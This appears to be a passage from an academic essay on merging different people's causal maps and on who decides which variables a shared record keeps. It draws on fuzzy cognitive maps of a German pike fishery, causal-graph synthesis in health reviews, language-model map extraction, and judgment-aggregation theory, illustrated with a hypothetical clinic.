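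The researchers drew up a list of concepts from focus groups, trial maps and the literature on pike, and everyone started with that list. People could ignore concepts on it or add their own on blank cards. The final list for all the maps had only 19 concepts, fewer than the average for a single person's map in Özesmi and Özesmi's studies. Those studies covered broader subjects, but the difference suggests how much a standard list can narrow people's vocabulary.

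The list made the maps easy to combine, but it removed the mismatch before anyone could study it. Given a card labelled "blood factors", Ana and Ben would both draw an arrow from it to D, and their maps would not show that Ana meant the total and Ben meant the difference. Aminpour and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply where people disagree about what a system consists of.

They combined the maps in two ways. The simpler way was to average each arrow's weight over the people who drew it. The other was to do this separately for anglers, club managers and fisheries managers, and then take the median of the three averages. They compared the second kind of map with the scientists' map on several measures:

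- *Strong arrows*: Of all the arrows with a weight of at least 0.33 in either map, about 70 per cent were in both. The figure was 53 to 63 per cent for each group on its own, and about 30 per cent for a map built from random arrows.
- *Overall structure*: The combined map was closer to the scientists' map than any single group's map was, according to a mathematical measure of how similar two networks are.
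- *Simulated changes*: The researchers fixed the values of randomly chosen concepts in 10,000 scenarios. On average, the combined map's results were closer to the scientists' than those of any single group.

The simulations compare the effects of interventions only between one map and another, and the scientists' map may itself be wrong about the fishery. Some of the agreement could also come from shared teaching, since German anglers have to take a 30-hour course to get a licence and managers receive further training.

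Adding more people eventually made the combined map less like the scientists' when the researchers used the simpler method, but more like it when they used the median. Aminpour and colleagues attribute this to social influence, which leads people in the same group to share mistakes. But the averaging formula may be enough to explain it. If only one person out of 218 draws an arrow and gives it a weight of 0.9, the average over everyone who drew it is 0.9, while the average over all 218 people would be 0.004. As more people join, the simpler method keeps more stray arrows at their full weight. The median removes an arrow if nobody in two of the three groups drew it, assuming that a missing arrow counts as zero.

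Schuerkamp, Giabbanelli and colleagues likewise warn in *How to Combine Models?* that the default way of combining fuzzy cognitive maps can spread one participant's errors. Counting every missing arrow as zero wouldn't solve the problem either, because some people may never have considered the arrows they left out. The researcher would need to know what each person considered, which Friedenberg and Halpern's focus function records.

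### Merging variables from health studies

Health researchers face a similar problem when they review studies that measured different things. Ferguson, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)*, propose a procedure for turning such studies into one causal graph. They demonstrate it on research about whether parents' drinking affects how much their adolescent children drink. It has four steps:

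1. *Mapping*: Draw a graph of each study's conclusions, with an arrow from the supposed cause to the outcome. Draw arrows from each control variable to both of them, and connect the control variables to each other.
2. *Translation*: Check each arrow in both directions. Ask whether the cause comes first, whether the effect is plausible, whether a theory supports it, and whether the outcome would differ if everyone had one value of the cause instead of another. Keep, reverse or delete the arrow, and record the reasons.
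3. *Synthesis*: Put all the remaining arrows into a single graph, and check any new pairs of variables in the same way.
4. *Recombination*: Merge variables that are similar enough to count as one.

In an invented study, researchers control for adolescents' use of other substances when estimating the effect of parents' past drinking. In the first step, Ferguson and colleagues therefore draw an arrow from the adolescents' substance use to their parents' past drinking. In the second, they reverse it because the parents' drinking came first. They then combine this graph with one from a real study by Seljamo and others, which also included family structure and the age at which adolescents started drinking. The combined graph raises questions that neither study could have answered alone. The reviewers reject an arrow from family structure to the adolescent's sex, but accept one from the age of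 first drinking to the use of other substances.

This procedure avoids treating a connection as absent just because a study didn't address it. Ferguson and colleagues regard a missing arrow as a stronger claim than an arrow, so they begin with every connection and remove only those they can argue against. The drawback is that many of the remaining arrows rest on the reviewers' judgment, and they acknowledge that much of the final graph depends more on theory than on evidence.

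Only the last step changes the variables. Ferguson and colleagues give two signs that reviewers may merge a pair. One is support from theory, for example if both variables belong to a broader concept or researchers use their names interchangeably. Parental monitoring and granting autonomy could both become "parenting practice". The other is that both variables have arrows from the same causes and to the same effects.

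LDL and HDL could pass both tests, but an intervention on the merged variable would be ambiguous. Parenting practice could have the same problem. If monitoring reduces drinking and autonomy increases it, advice to do "more" of the merged variable doesn't specify which one to increase. Reviewers would need to compare the signs and sizes of the effects as well as the arrows.

*Constructing Directed Acyclic Graphs (DAGs) to Inform Tobacco Cessation Intervention Research* applies the procedure to research on helping people quit smoking. Two reviewers independently extracted the arrows from each study, which guards against misreading. They also combined "digital access" and "digital inequities" into one category. If these terms have their usual meanings, the first is how much access people have and the second is how unevenly that access is distributed. Giving everyone the same additional access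 would change the first but not necessarily the second.

Reviewers sometimes use causal graphs because they can't combine the numerical results of different studies. *Systematic Review of Forensic Mental Health Patients on Conditional Discharge* used them because the data in the studies it reviewed were too varied for complex statistical comparisons. In such cases, the data needed to test a merged variable may also be missing.

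### Matching concepts with language models

Language models can extract causal maps from text much faster than people can. In *LLM for the development of FCM* (2026), the user supplies the concepts, a language model extracts data about them, and a program builds a fuzzy cognitive map from that data. As in the pike study, fixing the concepts in advance avoids the problem of matching them.

*Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent* (2025) uses one language model to turn a causal map into text and then rebuild the map from the text. In a map of the causes of depression, for example, the model has to recover an arrow from "appetite" to "fatigue or loss of energy". The researchers can check the rebuilt map against the original, but there is no correct answer to check against when aligning two people's maps.

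In *The Agentic Leash* (2026), language models extract maps from documents or transcribed speech. They can split a long text into parts, make a map of each and mix the maps. To mix them correctly, they must recognise when two parts describe the same concept. The paper predicts that the process will work across different sources, partly because causal language is fairly standard. That should help the models recognise phrases such as "leads to" and "reduces", but it is a weaker reason to expect them to match the concepts those phrases connect, since two doctors can mean different things by "cholesterol".

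These tasks don't measure how often a language model would agree with human judges about which of two people's concepts match. Even frequent agreement would show only that the model had learned how people use the words, not that the matched variables have the same effects. People also group LDL with HDL, though their effects differ.

### Testing a match by intervening

The projects relied on different evidence for their matches:

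| Case | How the variables were matched | Evidence for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Battery coating | By hand, with an algorithm for the values | Fit to experimental results, and prediction |
| Kızılırmak Delta | From concepts that people named themselves | Wording, with interviews to clarify it |
| Pike fishery | With a standard list of concepts | Wording on the list |
| Adolescent drinking | By reviewers | Theory and the pattern of arrows |

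The battery study came closest to a test by intervention, because technicians had set the gap themselves. In a better test, both laboratories would coat electrodes at the same new setting after the algorithm had learned its map, and the researchers would then translate Warwick's result and compare it with the French one. Reviewers of health studies could look for trials that changed only parental monitoring and trials that changed only autonomy. If the effects on drinking differed, the reviewers should keep the two variables separate.

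Aminpour's paper is also a chapter of Aminpour Mohammadabadi's (2020) dissertation, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems*. Another chapter uses maps from fishing communities on the Atlantic coast of the United States to predict how people would respond to climate change. It reports a perfect match between people's perceptions, these predictions and the observed pattern of climate disturbances. This is evidence that the maps are informative, but it doesn't show that their variables correspond, because two people could both make good predictions while using the same word for different variables.

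The German fishery offered a chance for a more direct test. According to *A long road to shared understanding*, by Arlinghaus, Gray and colleagues, Arlinghaus's group collected the anglers' maps in 2010 as a baseline for a study in which anglers and scientists would carry out field experiments together. Plans changed, and the maps went unused until Arlinghaus met Gray at a conference. In a joint field experiment, researchers could ask each angler beforehand what would happen if a club added young pike to a particular lake, and what would count as an improvement in the habitat. Two anglers who had drawn the same arrow might give different answers, and researchers could then check their predictions against what happened in the lake.

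## Who decides which distinctions are kept

Experiments can show how two people's variables are related, but not which one a group should record if it can't record both. Suppose Ana and Ben work at a clinic whose patient form has one box for the two factors, L and H. Ana wants to reduce the risk of E, and Ben the risk of D. The staff can bring a patient to any value that the form records. If a value covers two states, we again assume an even mix. As before, staff who know the full state can reduce either risk to 0.1.

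If the form records Ana's total, Ben's best result rises from 0.1 to 0.2. If it records Ben's difference, Ana's rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the form gives her no information about E, because the risk of E is 0.3 at every value. Recording the full state, the common refinement of the total and the difference, raises neither person's risk but needs four values instead of three.

The form also influences which treatment people choose. Staff who know only the total will aim for 0, because it gives the lowest risk of E and no other total gives a lower risk of D. Staff who know only the difference will aim for −1, because it gives the lowest risk of D and seems not to affect the risk of E. Nobody has a reason to object in either case, but among 100 patients, aiming for 0 leads to 20 cases of D and 10 of E, while aiming for −1 leads to 10 of D and 30 of E. If the form recorded the full state, the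 staff would see that they had to choose between states 00 and 01, and so decide how much each illness matters, but whoever picks the total or the difference for the form makes that decision for them.

### Good variables as a matter of causal fact

On one view, the causal facts determine which variables are good, whatever anyone wants to use them for. Woodward's criteria for choosing variables come closest to spelling this out. As Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists them, a researcher should look for variables that:

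1. are well-defined targets for intervention, so that there is a clear answer about what would happen if somebody changed them;
2. have unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest;
3. can in principle change independently of the other variables' values;
4. satisfy the causal Markov condition, which requires each variable to be independent of everything except its own effects once we know its direct causes;
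5. allow causal relationships that are as close to deterministic as possible;
6. have effects that stay the same when background conditions change;
7. produce a graph that accurately represents what depends on what.

Ana's total fails the second of these criteria for D, and Ben's difference fails it for E. Using both variables together fails the third, because only four of their nine combinations correspond to a state. L and H do better, so a clinic studying both illnesses has a good reason to record them separately. But the second criterion refers to "variables of interest", and none of the seven criteria determines whether the clinic should be interested in D, E or both. If the form has room for only three values, the total passes for a clinic that studies E, and the difference passes for one that studies D.

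Woodward presents his criteria as means to a broad aim, such as causal explanation or prediction, and not to one researcher's preferences. He argues that once we have chosen the aim, the system under study determines which variables serve it. This is a good reply to the objection that purposes make causal claims subjective, since the risk of D in state 10 is 0.4 whether or not anybody cares about D. But Ana and Ben both want causal explanations, so the broad aim doesn't settle their dispute.

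It is also unclear whether the criteria give Ana a reason to prefer her total to the full state, since both predict E equally well. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, raises this problem for interventionism, the theory that explains causation in terms of possible interventions. She argues that the theory puts too few constraints on variables, so it either gives no reason to prefer a high-level explanation to a detailed one or favors high-level explanations too strongly. She is criticizing Woodward's 2003 version, so his later criteria may address part of the objection. In the clinic, though, the total's obvious advantage is that it takes less work to record.

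Rice objects that Woodward's criteria help only people who want causal explanations, but this matters little to a clinic that wants to know the effects of treatments. His more important point is that scientists have to build models from the measurements, data and techniques they have, which he calls the "tyranny of availability", so they can claim only that their variables are the best of those available. If the clinic's old records contain only totals, whoever designed them has already decided against Ben, perhaps without having heard of D.

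### Good variables for a particular user

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, argue that the right level of detail depends on what the user values. They criticize the method of Chalupka and colleagues, which groups values of a cause that have exactly the same effects. In their example, a person is deciding whether to smoke Marlboros, another brand or nothing. The probability of dying before 50 is 0.026 with Marlboros and 0.024 with another brand, so the method keeps the brands apart, although the difference hardly matters to anyone. The method also groups outcomes that are as likely as each other under every choice. Living past 90 happens to be exactly as likely as dying before 50 under all three choices, so the method puts an early death and a very long life in the same category.

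Kinney and Watson propose to merge values only if this doesn't reduce the best result the user can expect. Let u(c, e) be the utility of cause c together with outcome e. The expected utility of setting the cause to c is then:

EU(c) = sum over all outcomes e of u(c, e) × P(e under do(C = c))

Two values of the cause are equivalent if both have the highest expected utility of any available value, or if neither does. Two outcomes are equivalent if the user values them equally whatever the cause. With the utilities in the example, not smoking has an expected utility of about 1,947, Marlboros 1,772 and other brands 1,729. Marlboros and other brands therefore merge, while early death and long life remain separate.

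Kinney and Watson also reanalysed the El Niño data of Chalupka and colleagues, which cover wind and sea temperature in the Pacific over 13,140 weeks. The original method found four wind patterns. Their algorithm, set up for a user who strongly prefers temperatures near 26°C, found only one distinctive pattern, an extreme form of the westerly wind that helps cause El Niño. A user with different preferences might need different categories for the same winds.

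Kinney and Watson consider the objection that such an algorithm discovers nothing and merely "regurgitates the interests of an arbitrary agent". They answer that scientific discovery is always directed at some goal. They could add that a user's interests never determine the categories alone. Ben wants to avoid D, but he has to learn from experiments that state 01 has the lowest risk.

When the criterion is applied to the clinic, if Ana and Ben value only low risk, Ana needs to distinguish only state 00 from the rest, and Ben only state 01. The common refinement of these two partitions is {00}, {01}, {10, 11}. It has three values, as many as the total or the difference, and is the only variable with three or fewer values that lets both Ana and Ben achieve a risk of 0.1. Neither of them can calculate this variable from their own records, so the clinic has to combine their records or measure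 L and H.

The drawback of this economy is that the criterion merges all the options that aren't the best, however much they differ. Suppose the drug that produces state 01 becomes unavailable. Ben's best remaining choice is state 00 or 11, with a risk of 0.2. But his two-valued variable puts both in the same cell as state 10, and an even mix of the three has a risk of about 0.27. We could instead merge only states with the same expected utility, a relation that Kinney and Watson use as a step in their method. This recovers Ana's total and Ben's difference, and their common refinement again has four values. Starting from the causal facts is safer here, because a variable that separates all states with different risks of D remains useful when the available treatments change.

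Ludwig (2015) argues in *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal* that statements about things like obesity or depression are true or false only relative to a choice of categories, and that this choice often depends on values other than the pursuit of truth. The clinic's case supports a weaker conclusion, that the choice of variables affects which truths are discovered. "Changing the difference doesn't change the average risk of E" and "changing L and H changes the risk of E" are both true whatever anyone values, but a clinic that records only the difference will discover only the first.

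### Changing the questions

If the choice of variables can favour one person, somebody may make it for that reason. Economists have studied a similar problem in groups that vote on yes-or-no questions. In *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (2016), Dietrich imagines a central bank whose chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise. He knows that a majority disagrees. He therefore takes this question off the agenda and replaces it with two others:

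| Question | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will prices rise? | yes | no | no | no |
| Will the economy grow? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| If it grows, will prices rise? | yes | yes | no | yes |

The majority's answers to the new questions imply that prices will rise, so the chair gets his way although nobody has changed their mind. Dietrich defines three ways in which a voting rule could resist this, and works out which rules qualify:

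- *Basic* insensitivity: Any proposition on two agendas gets the same answer on both. The rule must decide each proposition from people's opinions about that proposition alone, and its answers must remain coherent when somebody adds new ones.
- *Full* insensitivity: The same holds for propositions that the group's answers merely imply. If an agenda contains more than one issue, the only such rules are dictatorships and rules that ignore everybody's opinions.
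- *Focal* insensitivity: Nobody can reverse a judgment, explicit or implied, that every member shares. If the rule also respects complete unanimity, it must always adopt the full set of answers of some member, though not necessarily the same member each time.

The bank's majority vote violates full insensitivity but satisfies basic insensitivity because no question appears on both agendas. A rule that respects unanimity and has both basic and focal insensitivity must be dictatorial on almost every agenda. The exceptions are agendas with at most two issues and *nested* agendas, in which each proposition implies the next. For example, "Ana's total is at most 0" implies "Ana's total is at most 1". Majority voting works for any number of such thresholds on a single ordered variable.

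The chair's trick also works with variables. Suppose three doctors disagree about a patient's state, and their opinions are 10, 01 and 11. If they vote on L and H separately, two of the three choose 1 for each factor. They conclude that the patient is in state 11, which has a total of 2 and a 0.5 risk of E. If they vote on the total instead, two of the three choose 1, which gives a risk of 0.3. Someone who wanted the case to look less serious would ask for a vote on the total.

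Dietrich's results apply less well to votes about causes. He assumes that everyone has an opinion on every proposition and keeps it when the agenda changes. But the prison experts who left out tension had no opinion about it, and adding tension changed what "crowding directly causes violence" meant. So the result of a vote can change because the same wording now has a different meaning. A group can avoid this by stating what it holds fixed, or by asking only whether one thing causes another at all. Woodward originally defined causation relative to a set of variables, and according to *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022), he later dropped this relativity from his most general notion of a cause.

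The impossibility results also don't extend to probabilities, since linear pooling has the marginalisation property and still lets everybody's opinion count.

The choice of variables can affect the result in a way that no pooling rule can correct. In the clinic, everyone supports state 00 if the form records only the total, and state 01 if it records only the difference. Both votes are unanimous, so a rule that respects unanimity would adopt whichever state the designer's choice of variable favors. People can guard against this only when they decide what the form will record.

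### Three ways to decide

The clinic could keep every distinction that somebody needs. Staff would have to reveal only which states they want to tell apart, not why or how much they care. For Ana and Ben, this means recording all four states. The burden falls on the people who take the measurements and on the patients who give the samples, many of whom gain nothing from the extra detail. The person who asks for a distinction may not share that burden, so she has little reason to hold back, and each request can multiply the number of cells. The clinic could ask her to name an outcome whose risk differs between the states she wants to tell apart. She would then have to reveal her purpose, but her colleagues could check the claim.

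Keeping only the distinctions that a majority needs would limit the burden. Each person would say which pairs of states they need to tell apart. Suppose Carla joins Ana and Ben, and needs to know only whether L exceeds H. Only Ana needs to tell 00 from 11, while at least two of the three need each of the other distinctions. The clinic would therefore adopt Ben's difference, and Ana's lowest achievable risk would rise from 0.1 to 0.3. A majority can impose such a loss on a minority even if keeping the distinction would add almost no burden.

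Majority votes on which pairs of values to merge can also be inconsistent. Suppose one doctor needs to know whether an illness is present, another needs to know whether it is severe, and a third needs to know neither. A majority would merge "absent" with "mild" and "mild" with "severe", but keep "absent" apart from "severe". No variable can satisfy all three votes, because the first two merges also put "absent" and "severe" together.

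The clinic could instead minimise the greatest loss that anyone suffers. Between the total and the difference, it would choose the total, because Ben's loss of 0.1 under the total is smaller than Ana's loss of 0.2 under the difference. If it could use any variable with three values, it would choose {00}, {01}, {10, 11}, under which neither of them loses anything. With only two values, the greatest loss can't fall below 0.1, and three variables tie: whether the state is 00, the value of L, and the value of H. Ana prefers the first, under which she loses nothing, while Ben prefers either of the others, which halve his loss to 0.05. The clinic needs another rule to break the tie.

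This procedure requires people to reveal the most, because they have to report how bad each outcome is for them and the clinic has to put their answers on a common scale. Kinney and Watson note that we can derive a person's utilities from data about her preferences, but this doesn't show how her losses compare with somebody else's. If the clinic compares only increases in risk, it treats a case of D as being as bad as a case of E. If D is more than twice as bad, Ben's loss is greater and the clinic should adopt his difference instead, which gives Ben a reason to exaggerate how bad D is for him.

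The procedure also ignores how many people suffer each loss. If the clinic has 1,000 patients who need protection from D and ten who need protection from E, adopting the total causes 100 avoidable cases of D, while adopting the difference would cause two of E. Counting cases would reverse the decision, but then a small group with a rare illness could lose every time.

It makes sense for the clinic to look first for a variable that leaves nobody worse off, and to vote or weigh losses only if measuring that variable is too expensive. But all three procedures cover only stated purposes. A patient at risk of a third illness may depend on the distinction between states 10 and 11, which neither Ana nor Ben needs for their best treatment. If the clinic keeps measuring L and H separately in a sample of patients, someone who later studies that illness can find out what the form leaves out.
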